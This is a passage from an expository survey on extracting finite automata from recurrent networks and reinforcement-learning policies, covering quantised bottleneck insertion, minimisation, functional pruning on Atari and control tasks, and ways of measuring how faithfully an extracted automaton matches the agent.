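| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |

The automaton was more accurate than the network it came from because the network's memory drifted as strings got longer, while an automaton's states stay fixed. This difference is useful for learning the language, but it is an error in an explanation of the network, because the automaton doesn't reproduce the network's mistakes on long strings.

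Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993), found the same drift and forced the memory to take discrete values during training. In a related proposal from about the same time, Das and Mozer treated each memory vector as a discrete state plus noise from imprecise weights, and had the network recover the most probable state as it learned.

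### An objection to grouping nearby vectors

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that these methods were wrong to group vectors by how close together they are. Two vectors, like two histories, can share a state only if they lead to the same outputs whatever inputs follow, and vectors that are close together may lead to different outputs.

Kolen's example was a network with three memory units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one of them. He started it from a thousand points in a ball of radius 0.01. After ten steps, all of them still gave the same output. By step 17 some gave A and others gave B, and by step 50 the points had spread across all the values the memory could take. An automaton extracted from this network would appear to choose its transitions at random, although the network is deterministic, and dividing the memory into smaller regions would only delay the split.

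He also showed that the choice of regions can change how complex a system appears. His example was a set of dots rotating at different speeds, where an observer regularly notes which region each dot is in. With two regions, left and right, the recorded sequences form a context-free language, which no finite automaton can recognize. With three regions, the same motion produces a context-sensitive language, which is more complex still.

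### Quantised bottleneck insertion

Koul and colleagues presented their method at ICLR in 2019. As far as they knew, it was the first to learn a finite-memory version of a continuous recurrent policy. Unlike most earlier methods, it does the grouping inside the trained network, which then runs with a finite memory. Later work on extracting automata from policies builds on this method.

The grouping comes from a quantised bottleneck network. This is an autoencoder, which compresses a vector into a short code and then reconstructs the vector from it:

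b(x) = D(quantise(E(x)))

E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and the middle step rounds each entry of the code to −1, 0 or 1. A code with four entries has 81 possible values, and one with eight has 6,561. Koul and colleagues chose three levels because a reader might be able to interpret them as a negative, absent or positive influence.

The zero level needs a special activation function in the encoder's last layer. The usual choice, tanh, is steepest at 0, so a small change in its input moves the output away from 0, and the encoder has trouble learning to produce that level. Koul and colleagues replaced it with a function that is flatter around zero:

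φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

At x = 0, the slopes of the two terms are 1.5 and −1.5, so they cancel. For large positive and negative inputs, φ still approaches 1 and −1. An input of 0.3 gives 0.29 with tanh but 0.08 with φ. If the encoder rounds to the nearest level, inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8 become 0, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh.

Rounding causes another problem in training, which adjusts weights by following the slope of the error. A rounding function has a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so it provides no information about how to adjust the encoder's weights. Koul and colleagues used a common workaround called the straight-through estimator, which rounds as normal but treats the rounding function's slope as 1 when updating the weights. Zeng and colleagues had done something similar in 1993, using a step function to run the network and a smooth function to compute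 the updates.

The method trains one autoencoder on memory vectors recorded while the policy runs and another on observation features. It then inserts both into the network, so that the features pass through their autoencoder before they reach the memory, and the memory passes through its own before the next step. Koul and colleagues call the result a Moore machine network. It still computes its transitions and actions with neural networks, but its memory and inputs can each take only finitely many values. They also tried to train such networks from scratch, but couldn't get good ones for Atari.

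The reconstructions aren't perfect, so the new network may act differently from the original. If its performance drops, fine-tuning trains it on recorded runs to match the original policy's probability for each action. This was much more stable than training it only to choose the same action. Probabilities contain more information because they distinguish a near tie between two actions from a clear preference.

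Inserting the autoencoder also answers part of Kolen's objection. At every step, the autoencoder replaces the memory vector with one of a finite set of reconstructions, so small differences within a group disappear before they can grow. The next memory code then depends only on the current one and the code for the observation. But this is true of the modified network, not necessarily the original. If small differences grow in the original, the two networks may come to behave differently, so anyone explaining the original still has to compare them.

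### From codes to a small Moore machine

To extract the automaton, the program runs the modified network and records each memory code, the observation code that follows, the next memory code and the action. Every memory code that occurs becomes a state, and every observation code becomes a symbol. The program then fills in a transition table with one row per state and one column per symbol.

Suppose that a network for the parcel robot uses four memory codes. A dash marks a combination that never occurred.

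| Memory code | Action | reads n | reads p | reads o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start of the episode) | left | A | C | – |
| B (after a delivery) | left | B | C | – |
| C (just picked up a parcel) | right | D | – | – |
| D (further along with the parcel) | right | D | – | B |

Minimisation merges states when doing so changes no recorded action. States with different actions have to stay separate, so the only possible merges are A with B and C with D. A and B can merge because both lead to A or B on n and to C on p. C and D both lead to D on n. Only D has an entry for o, because the robot can't reach the office one step after picking up a parcel, so C and D can merge too. The result is the hand-drawn two-state machine with the labels "left" and "right".

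As in state merging, missing data can allow a merge. The merge of C and D relied partly on an empty cell. Koul and colleagues used an algorithm that Marvin Paull and Stephen Unger published in 1959 for machines with incomplete tables. Empty cells become more common as tables grow. A typical table for Pong has about 380 states and 370 symbols, or roughly 140,000 cells, and a run fills only the cells whose state and symbol occur together.

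Koul and colleagues also merged symbols. If the observation autoencoder gave each of the three middle cells of the corridor its own code, all three codes would lead to the same next state from any given state, so the program would combine them into a single symbol, n.

### Tests with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks where they knew the smallest correct machine. In their Mode Counter environments, a hidden mode takes one of four values and changes after a certain number of steps. The agent has one action for each mode and earns a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if it chose the right action at every step. It observes a number between 0 and 1. At informative steps, the quarter of the range that contains this number reveals the mode, but at other steps the number is noise.

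The three versions of the task need different kinds of memory:

- In Amnesia, the mode changes at random after every step and every observation is informative, so the agent needs no memory.
- In Blind, no observation is informative, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent has to keep count of the steps.
- In Tracker, only the first observation of each mode is informative, so the agent has to remember the mode and count how long it has lasted.

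Koul and colleagues trained a recurrent network with eight memory units on each version, using imitation of the known best policy instead of reinforcement learning. All the networks appeared to be optimal. For each network, they tried four combinations of code lengths.

| Task | States before minimisation | States after minimisation | Smallest correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6 to 7 | 4 | 4 |
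| Blind | 12 to 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Tracker | 23 to 91 | 10, but 50 in one setting | 10 |

The range for Blind leaves out a printed value of 5, because that value must be a mistake: minimisation can't increase the number of states from 5 to 10.

The method recovered the correct machine in 11 of the 12 settings. Four of the modified networks were perfect once the autoencoders were inserted, and seven more became perfect after fine-tuning, including one that had scored 78%. The exception was Tracker with the shortest codes for both memory and observations, where accuracy stayed at 98%. Inserting either autoencoder alone caused no errors, so the failure came from their combined inaccuracy.

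The machines also correctly showed what each policy depended on. The machine for Blind had only one symbol, so observations couldn't affect its transitions. In the machine for Amnesia, a given symbol always led to the same state, whatever the current state, so the past couldn't affect the action.

The other test used the seven Tomita grammars, with "accept" and "reject" as the actions. The recurrent networks had ten memory units and learned from strings of 1 to 50 symbols. Because the input was already a string of 0s and 1s, the method needed an autoencoder only for the memory. Each pair of numbers shows how many states the machine had before and after minimisation.

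| Strings that the grammar accepts | 8-entry code | 16-entry code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. only 1s | 13 → 2 | 28 → 2 |
| 2. repetitions of 10 | 13 → 3 | 14 → 3 |
| 3. no odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 34 → 5 | 39 → 5 |
| 4. no three 0s in a row | 17 → 4 | 18 → 4 |
| 5. an even number of 0s and of 1s | 192 → 115 | 316 → 4 |
| 6. number of 1s minus number of 0s is a multiple of 3 | 100 → 12 | 518 → 11 |
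| 7. 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any run may be empty | 25 → 5 | 107 → 5 |

With the longer code, the method found the correct machine for every grammar except the sixth, where it produced more than the three states needed. The original network for that grammar was 99% accurate, so some of the extra states may come from the network's mistakes. For the fifth grammar, the original network made no errors on the test strings, but the shorter code reduced its accuracy to 96% and produced 115 states instead of 4.

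In the failures on Tracker and the fifth grammar, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, while the number of states grew by a factor of 5 in one case and almost 29 in the other. Minimisation preserves every recorded action, including the wrong ones, so it must keep the states that produce them. A large extracted machine may therefore be the result of codes that were too short rather than a policy with a complicated memory.

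Weiss and colleagues had already recovered all seven grammars with their version of L*, so the newer method was less reliable on this benchmark. But the newer method can also handle continuous observations such as images, which don't come with the finite alphabet that L* needs.

### Six Atari games

For Atari games, nobody knew the correct machine or its size. Koul and colleagues used A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train policies with 32 memory units on small greyscale images. The games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same result. To give the autoencoders more varied data, they let each policy play for a random number of steps and then replaced some of its actions with random ones. The memory codes had 64 or 128 entries and the observation codes had 100 or 400, giving four settings per game.

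| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
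| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

A memory code with 64 entries has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but the Pong network used fewer than 400 of them. Minimisation then reduced these to three states, one for each action, in three of the four settings. No machine that uses all three actions could be smaller.

In the three-state Pong machine, each symbol leads to the same state whatever came before. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy is purely reactive, meaning it chooses each action from the current image alone. Danesh and colleagues later revised this conclusion because their Pong policies kept a perfect score even when their actions no longer depended on the image.

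The machines for Bowling and Freeway have only one symbol, so their actions depend on the time step and not on the screen. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the policy presses "up" at every step. Koul and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could have discovered this from a list of its actions. The policy scores 21, compared with 30.3 for an earlier deep Q-network. The Bowling policy, which is less obvious to someone watching the game, plays an opening sequence and then repeats a fixed loop of actions.

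The Bowling machine's size still depended on the code length. It had 33 states with 64 entries and 24 with 128. When there is only one input symbol, a given sequence of actions that ends in a loop has only one smallest machine. The two modified networks therefore probably played different sequences, although both scored 60. An equal score doesn't show that a modified network still follows the original policy step by step.

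In Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders, the machines used both memory and observations. Koul and colleagues didn't work out what the individual states and symbols meant. Interpreting them is harder than interpreting handwritten events such as "picked up a parcel", because each symbol is a group of image codes. Christoffersen and colleagues make the related objection that the transitions of quantised memory aren't a direct function of the history of states and actions.

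### A rare step that the codes lost

Fine-tuning didn't fully restore the scores in two games. The best Breakout network reached 423 points, or 55% of the original score, and the best Space Invaders network reached 1,430, or 79%. Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare parts of the games that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly.

In Breakout, the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original policy did this, but the modified network didn't, so it waited until the game timed out. An autoencoder learns to reduce its average error over all the recorded vectors, and a moment that occurs once in a long game has little effect on that average. The modified network could therefore match the original at almost every step and still lose nearly half the points.

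Minimisation can't restore the missing step, because it starts from the modified network's transitions. The 8 to 11 states for Breakout accurately describe a network that gets stuck after the first board. A reader who took them as a description of the original policy would wrongly conclude that it gets stuck too. Koul and colleagues called for better ways to train autoencoders on states that are rare but important. More recent work has also looked for alternatives to trained codes. *Differentiable Exact Learning*, for example, includes a method that groups memory vectors directly by their geometry.

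### Using a policy's automaton to model the environment

An automaton extracted from a recurrent policy can also help an agent learn. Shahar and Brafman (2023) used one to model regular decision processes, whose dynamics follow a finite automaton. Brafman and De Giacomo introduced these processes in 2019. The first learning algorithms for them tried to infer the automaton directly from recorded histories, which works poorly in larger environments.

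Shahar and Brafman first use deep reinforcement learning to train a recurrent policy without an explicit automaton. They then generate an automaton that reflects the policy's structure. They reuse the training data to turn this automaton into a Markov decision process, which they solve to get a new policy. This approach needed much less data on both existing and new benchmarks.

Suppose the automaton extracted from the parcel robot's recurrent policy has the states "empty" and "carrying". A program can label every step of the recorded episodes with the automaton state and count how often each action led to each outcome from the same cell and state. The automaton helps because it groups thousands of different histories into a few combinations of cell and state, each with enough examples to estimate probabilities and rewards. An ordinary planning algorithm can then find the best action for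 each combination.

The new policy is finite from the start. If the agent uses it in place of the recurrent network, the automaton is the agent's memory, so the explanation must match the behaviour. A Moore machine extracted from an Atari network may not match the agent's behaviour if the original network still plays the game.

The policy's automaton may not record what a model of the environment needs, because it contains only what the recurrent policy learned to remember. For example, the eight states of the robot on a timer only count steps. On the robot's usual route, the count also shows whether it has a parcel. But the training data include exploratory moves, and after an early turn the count no longer indicates what the robot is carrying. The model would then average the rewards for arriving with and without a parcel, so the planner couldn't identify which visits to the office are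 worth making.

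## Is the smallest automaton the right explanation?

Minimisation preserves a machine's recorded actions but ignores what its states mean to a person. Danesh and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop quantised bottleneck insertion, found it very difficult to work out what individual states did in minimal Atari machines. In 2021 they proposed starting from the larger machine, before minimisation. Their method simplifies how the machine is drawn, finds the states where observations affect what happens next, and tests which of those branches affect the score. It overturned the earlier interpretation of the Pong agent. However, removing a branch without losing points doesn't prove that the agent ignores it.

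### How merging can hide a policy

The parcel robot on a timer, which ignores what it sees, shows what can go wrong. When the shelf is full, the robot reads n n n p n n n o on every round trip. A machine built from these trips has eight states in a ring, each with one recorded symbol.

| States | Action | Recorded symbol | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, L3 | left | n | L2, L3, L4 |
| L4 | left | p | R1 |
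| R1, R2, R3 | right | n | R2, R3, R4 |
| R4 | right | o | L1 |

Nothing in the table separates the four "left" states, because L4 never read n and the other three never read p. Minimisation therefore merges them, along with the four "right" states. The resulting two-state machine switches from "left" to "right" on p and back on o, exactly like the machine for the robot that watches for the parcel. It reproduces every recorded action, but a reader would wrongly conclude that picking up a parcel makes the robot turn round.

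Something similar seems to have happened with the Atari machines. With the shorter codes, Danesh and colleagues' Boxing machine had 1,274 states and 1,270 symbols. None of the states was a decision point, a state from which the next state depends on the observation. The minimal version had 19 states, all of them decision points. Merging had turned a fixed sequence of states into a machine whose every step seemed to depend on the screen.

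The three-state Pong machine that Koul and colleagues interpreted as purely reactive had 373 states and 372 symbols before minimisation, so most of its symbols probably occurred at only one point in the machine. If so, the recordings can't show whether the image or the memory determined the next action.

Merged states are also hard to name. In the minimal machine for Ms Pac-Man, four very different screens lead out of the same state: one from early in the game, with plenty left to eat; two from the middle, one with a ghost very close and one with no threat; and one from near the end. Danesh and colleagues consider such states misleading. This complaint is weaker than the one about false decision points, because there could be a good reason for a policy to treat screens the same way even if they look different to a person.

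### From the full machine to its decision points

The method begins with four reductions:

1. A sequence of states with no branches becomes a single arc, labelled with its length. For the robot on a timer, the whole ring becomes one arc of eight steps.
2. If the machine goes round a loop only once per visit, the program writes the loop out as part of the sequence.
3. If several symbols lead from one state to the same next state, their arcs become one arc, labelled with the number of symbols.
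4. A person marks the steps at the beginning and end of an episode when actions have no effect, and each of these periods becomes a single arc.

The states that remain are the decision points. One Bowling machine went from 630 states to five decision points. In one Ms Pac-Man machine, removing the start and end of the episode reduced the decision points from 34 to 19.

Danesh and colleagues say that these reductions change only the drawing, not the agent's behaviour. Unrolling loops needs more care, because it makes the agent appear to leave a loop after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the parcel corridor has only three cells. The robot that watches for the parcel stays in its "left" state when it reads n in the middle cell and leaves that state when it reads p at the shelf. With a full shelf, it goes round this loop once per trip. Unrolling the loop would replace a rule about the parcel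 with a count of steps, so this robot would look like the one that uses a timer.

### Comparing the images behind two branches

The next step is to find out which parts of an image select one branch over another. The tool for this, called differential attention, takes two recorded images, o₁ and o₂, that led from the same decision point along different branches. The observation autoencoder gives each image a code, and the tool considers only the entries in which the two codes differ. Let f be the value of one such entry just before rounding. An existing technique called integrated gradients changes o₂ into o₁ gradually and adds up each pixel's contribution to the change in f. The contributions Sᵢ satisfy

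Σᵢ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

For example, if f is −0.7 for o₂ and 0.9 for o₁, the contributions add up to 1.6. The tool repeats this for every entry that differs and averages the sizes of the contributions to make one map. Integrated gradients normally starts from a blank or random image, which shows what a network responds to in general, but starting from the competing image shows what decides this particular choice.

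A map of influential pixels doesn't show whether the agent's choice matters, and measurements of memory have the same problem. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes an experiment that shrank an agent's memory vector by 1% and measured how much its action probabilities changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was greatest just before the ball reached the paddle. The paper notes that any disturbance might have its greatest effect at that moment, so the result may not mean that the agents used memory to time their shots.

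### Removing branches and measuring the score

Danesh and colleagues noticed that many decision points separated almost identical images, and that the behaviour after each branch often looked similar too. They suspected that these branches were accidents of training. If an agent learns to play well after either branch, training doesn't push it to stop choosing between them.

They tested this with functional pruning. At each decision point, the program removes the branches one at a time, starting with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken the missing branch, it takes the most used one instead. The program then plays the game and restores the branch if the score falls by more than a set amount.

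Unlike the earlier reductions, functional pruning can change the agent's behaviour. Danesh and colleagues use the analogy of a driver who has two equally good routes to a shop and chooses by whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver does use the temperature, but could always take the same route and arrive just as quickly. If pruning removes every decision point without hurting the score, they call the original policy a pruned open-loop policy.

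### The Pong policy

The Pong agent won every point with similar but not identical "kill shots" and finished with the maximum score of 21. After the reductions, its machine had a single decision point, S₁₉₇, which it reached once per round. The observation there determined which of three loops the machine took.

The images that selected two of these loops were almost indistinguishable. Differential attention highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. Closer inspection showed that the ball started in a very slightly different position in odd and even rounds, and the machine was responding to that difference.

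Pruning removed all but one of the loops, and the agent still scored 21. One fixed sequence of actions, repeated every round, was enough to win, so this policy didn't need its observations. The minimal machine had made it look like the opposite, a policy that needed only the current image. Minimization had also merged S₁₉₇ with unrelated states, which hid the response to odd and even rounds.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about this case. The text describes one decision point, but the results list two for the longer codes and none for the shorter ones. Pruning left no decision points in either machine.

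### Seven Atari games

The main experiments used two code lengths for each of seven deterministic games. In the table, the first number in each pair is for codes with 32 memory entries and 50 observation entries, and the second is for codes with 64 and 100.

| Game | States before pruning | Decision points before pruning | Decision points after pruning | States in the minimal machine | Score before pruning |
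|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 608 / 630 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,274 / 1,097 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 14 | 100 |
| Breakout | 2,479 / 1,659 | 4 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 11 | 404 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 728 / 895 | 43 / 34 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 9 | 3,060 |
| Pong | 383 / 384 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 / 2,244 | 46 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 16 / 17 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 / 1,914 | 102 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 11 | 1,820 |

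Scores did not fall in any game, and one Ms Pac-Man machine gained 20 points. The number of decision points before pruning depended on the codes as well as the policy. For Space Invaders, the shorter codes produced almost three times as many decision points as the longer ones.

In Bowling, both studies ended with open-loop machines, which ignore their observations. Koul and colleagues' machine had only one observation symbol even before minimisation. The 2021 machines had more than 500 symbols and five decision points, and became open-loop only after pruning. Their minimal versions still had 12 to 19 symbols, so someone who saw only those would have thought the observations mattered.

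Finding no decision points is less surprising when the game is deterministic. Neither the machine nor the game has any randomness, so every episode is identical, and replaying the recorded actions would earn the same score. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic game has such an open-loop solution, but argue that a recurrent network needn't learn one. Most of their policies had branches before pruning, so they hadn't learned one.

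The result is more informative in some games than in others. In Pong, it shows that one short loop works in every round, even though the ball's position differs. In Ms Pac-Man, the machine took most branches only once per episode and repeated no transition more than four times. Its pruned version, with 612 or 776 states, is therefore close to a script for one episode.

They repeated the analysis with policies trained by R2D2, a newer algorithm. These scored about 51,000 in Space Invaders and more than 380,000 in Seaquest, but only 18 or 19 in Bowling. The policies had up to 63 decision points before pruning and again none afterwards. No other research group appears to have published a replication.

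### Three control tasks

The method was also tested on three tasks with randomness, where a script is less likely to work. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it swings up a hanging two-link arm using a motor at the joint between the links. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a spacecraft. Each arrow shows the change from before pruning to after.

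| Task | States | Decision points | Score | Minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, shorter codes | 7 → 4 | 6 → 2 | 500 → 500 | 3 states, score 500 |
| Acrobot, shorter codes | 12 → 4 | 9 → 2 | −77.1 → −80.7 | 3 states, score −80 |
| Lunar Lander, shorter codes | 1,426 → 1,387 | 195 → 184 | 180.4 → 172.2 | 41 states, score 165 |
| Lunar Lander, longer codes | 1,389 → 1,321 | 249 → 230 | 204.9 → 197.3 | 19 states, score 147 |

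The branches that remained in CartPole make physical sense. The machine pushes the cart left at one decision point and right at the other. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity rises above a clear threshold, and the switch back depends on both the pole's velocity and its angle.

The Acrobot machine also alternates between two decision points. The first applies a torque of −1, which lifts the links against gravity. When the lower link can rise no further, the machine moves to the second, which applies a torque of +1 that adds to the pull of gravity as the arm swings back. When the upper link can rise no further, the machine returns to the first. Repeating this cycle builds enough momentum to reach the target height.

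The minimal Acrobot machine was harder to read than the one with four states. It has only three states, but it has 11 symbols instead of three, and every state leads to every other. Danesh and colleagues couldn't find a clear description of how it worked.

Minimisation also seems to have changed how the Lunar Lander agent behaved. With the longer codes, the score fell from 204.9 to 147 after minimisation, even though minimisation should preserve every recorded action. A likely reason is that random starts produced combinations of state and symbol that weren't in the recordings, so the merges determined what the machine did next. Random variation between test episodes may also have contributed.

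Pruning Lunar Lander removed only a few decision points, leaving 184 with the shorter codes and 230 with the longer ones. This suggests that the policy needs its observations, although a greedy search based on noisy scores could also have missed branches that were removable. Distance to the ground was usually the most influential feature, but the initial decision point chose between the three engines based on the craft's horizontal and vertical speed. These details help explain single decisions, but Danesh and colleagues found it hard to describe the machine as a whole.

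### An unnecessary branch can still affect the agent

Even if pruning shows that an agent would score just as well without a branch, the agent may still use that branch. The original Pong agent responds to the ball's starting position, so predicting its next actions requires knowing whether the round is odd or even. The pruned machine instead describes a simpler agent that wins just as often.

This difference matters most when the score leaves something out. Suppose a parcel robot stops whenever someone is standing in the corridor, but its reward counts only deliveries. If waiting had no effect on the number of deliveries, pruning would remove the branch for stopping, and the diagram would omit the behaviour that people in the building care about most.

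More recent experiments show that agents can be sensitive to history they don't need. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, trained agents on ten games, each with a version that hides information and one that doesn't. In the version that hides nothing, a good policy needs only the current screen. They measured how strongly each past observation affected the agent's estimate of future reward. With all seven kinds of memory they tested, observations from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial effect, even though the networks had a connection that let the policy bypass the memory.

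Wang and colleagues then added noise to one past frame, or shuffled the first few observations of an episode. Either change could alter an agent's decisions, sometimes long afterwards. A branch that pruning can remove without affecting normal play might therefore be the one through which an unusual observation changes the agent's behaviour.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects more broadly that extracting a machine changes the agent, and that researchers then treat the result as equivalent to the original even though the two work differently internally. This objection is stronger for pruning, which deliberately allows the behaviour to change.

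Whether an action matters for the score is also separate from whether it depends on the observation. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) replaced some of an agent's choices with a default, usually repeating the previous action. They ranked the states by how much this affected success, then restored the agent's own choices in the most important states first. In Pong, restoring its choices in 21% of the states recovered 90% of the original score.

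In Boxing, the score never recovered to 90%, even though Danesh and colleagues' Boxing machines had no decision points. The two groups used different policies, and Pouget and colleagues note that their tests missed many states in the larger games. Even without these differences, the results needn't conflict, because every action in a fixed sequence can be essential even if none depends on what the screen shows.

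### When the game is no longer predictable

A branch that is useless in a deterministic game may become essential when something unexpected happens. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested this with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a high-scoring sequence of actions and repeats it. With "sticky actions", the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the new one. This reduced the Brute's average score in Space Invaders from 1,432 to 148. A deep Q-network, which chooses actions from the screen, scored 673 without sticky actions and 687 with them.

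The pruned Atari machines got their scores without such disturbances. Running the original and pruned machines with sticky actions would show whether the removed branches help an agent recover. If the pruned machine's score collapsed and the original's did not, those branches would matter outside the deterministic game.

Another way to test for memorised play is to change what the agent sees. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018) reports that a trained Ms Pac-Man agent ignored an extra pellet right beside its usual path and carried on with its learned actions. A Space Invaders agent kept shooting from the left after the experimenters inverted the invaders' formation, and failed to clear them. These results support the suspicion that Atari agents often memorise their play. Such tests also show more directly than pruning does whether an agent responds to an observation.

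Danesh and colleagues had less success with their method on Atari games with randomness. The machine's paths in different episodes overlapped a little, but most states appeared in only some episodes, which left no compact set of decision points to examine. The researchers suggest that the quantisation or the reductions may be inadequate. Alternatively, the policies may store a large number of nearly fixed sequences and follow whichever one best matches the current situation. In that case the large machine would be an accurate description, and a simpler explanation would require training the agent differently. Their preliminary experiments don't settle which possibility is correct.

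Later work gives another reason not to infer open-loop behaviour from an automaton's shape alone. *Unraveling The Hidden Dynamical Structure In Recurrent Neural Policies* also reports experiments that disturbed agents whose memory had settled into a stable cycle. The memory left its cycle briefly and then returned, whether the disturbance was to the memory itself or to the agent's surroundings. The cycles persisted because the agent's actions kept producing the observations that drove its memory round the same path. An automaton extracted from undisturbed runs could therefore show a simple repeating cycle even though the agent was responding to what it saw at every step.

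## How closely does an extracted automaton match the agent?

Anyone who uses an extracted automaton to explain an agent needs to know the automaton's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the agent's behaviour. Researchers can count how often the automaton and the agent choose the same action, score the automaton's predictions of the agent's choices, compare the rewards they earn, or try to prove that the two are equivalent. An automaton can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

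### Agreement and predictive loss

To measure agreement, a program feeds the agent's recorded history to the automaton and calculates the percentage of steps at which both choose the same action. Even when this percentage is high, many long episodes can contain a disagreement. If the two agree on 99% of steps and disagreements are independent, a 100-step episode has no disagreements with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice, disagreements often come in runs, because an automaton that has moved to the wrong state may stay wrong for many steps. At the same agreement rate, more episodes then have no disagreements, but the rest have more of them.

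The comparison also doesn't show the consequences of a mistake, because the program keeps feeding the automaton the agent's history regardless of what the automaton chose. When the automaton controls the actions, one wrong choice can lead to situations the agent never encountered. Koul and colleagues' modified Breakout network cleared the first board but then got stuck because it failed to press the fire button, a single step in a long game.

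When an agent's policy is random, measuring how often an automaton picks the same action can rank a worse automaton above a perfect copy. Suppose that after some history the agent goes left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3. A perfect copy that makes its own random choices will match the agent's action 56% of the time, while an automaton that always goes left will match it 67% of the time.

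Predictive loss avoids this by comparing probabilities. If π(a | h) is the agent's probability of action a after history h, and q(a | h) is the automaton's, the cross-entropy loss is

L(h) = −Σₐ π(a | h) ln q(a | h)

The perfect copy has a loss of 0.64, and an automaton that gives each direction a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. The automaton that always goes left has an infinite loss because it gives zero probability to an action that the agent sometimes takes. The perfect copy's loss isn't 0 because the agent chooses randomly. Subtracting the perfect copy's loss from another automaton's loss gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only when the automaton's action probabilities match the agent's.

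Both measures are averages over recorded steps, many of which may be easy to predict without memory. Comparing the automaton with the best one-state machine, which uses only the current observation, shows how much the automaton's memory improves agreement. If the one-state machine agrees with the agent on 97% of steps and the extracted automaton on 98%, memory adds only one percentage point.

### Equal rewards, different behaviour

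The automaton can be tested by letting it act and comparing its reward with the agent's. This covers whole episodes, including the results of the automaton's mistakes. But two policies can earn the same reward in different ways. The parcel robot that watches for a parcel earns the same as the one that uses a timer, as long as the shelf is full. Danesh and colleagues' Atari machines kept their scores even after pruning removed every branch that depended on the screen.

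Comparing several outcomes can reveal errors that a single comparison would miss. Muškardin tested learned models of environments by calculating the probabilities of chosen events in the model and the real system. In one 72-state grid, a learned model was within 2.4 percentage points of the true probability for three events. For a fourth, reaching the goal within 20 steps while avoiding certain cells, it gave 21% when the true probability was 14%. The same test would work for a policy and its automaton, using events such as collisions or long waits that the reward may not count.

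### Why equivalence is so hard to prove

The strictest standard is formal equivalence, which requires the automaton and the agent to have the same action probabilities after every possible history. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) studied the corresponding question for recurrent language models, which assign a weight to every string. They proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a network with the ReLU activation function and unlimited numerical precision is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton.

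The proof uses the fact that a network with unlimited precision can store a stack of symbols in the digits of one memory value. Two stacks are enough to imitate any computer program, so a general test of equivalence could be used to determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Even for a finite set of strings, the equivalence problem is EXP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

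Real networks have limited precision, so their memory has finitely many possible values, but far too many to check one by one. Marzouk and de la Higuera also studied an approximate standard, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one string. When a network's weights form a valid probability distribution, a program can in principle approximate this difference. Approximating it over a finite set of strings is still NP-hard, and they say this result extends easily to networks with finite precision.

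A small distance of this kind can also be a poor sign of fidelity over long episodes. Suppose one policy chooses left or right 20 times by tossing a fair coin. A second policy does the same for 19 steps, then picks the last action so that the total number of lefts is even. The probabilities the two policies give to any particular sequence differ by only about one in a million. Yet only the second policy uses the history, and its last action depends on all 19 earlier choices.

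### Lexpop: extracting a controller and calculating its value

Hudák and colleagues avoid the equivalence problem by calculating exactly how well the extracted controller performs. Their system, Lexpop, trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning in a simulator that runs 256 copies of the environment at once. It then records about a million steps of the network's behaviour and extracts a finite-state controller from them. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in a finite model, calculates the controller's expected reward or its chance of reaching a goal.

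One of Lexpop's two ways to extract the controller is Alergia, which merges prefix-tree nodes whose recorded continuations have similar frequencies. Hudák and colleagues replaced its usual Hoeffding test with a chi-squared test, which checks whether one shared set of probabilities could plausibly have produced the counts at both nodes. The chi-squared test needs less data to tell nodes apart: for frequencies of 30% and 50% at the 5% setting, it separates them after about 47 visits each, compared with 185 for the Hoeffding test. The resulting controllers are slightly larger. Muškardin had compared the two tests in an active learner and slightly preferred Hoeffding, because it tended to give more accurate models while keeping learning efficient.

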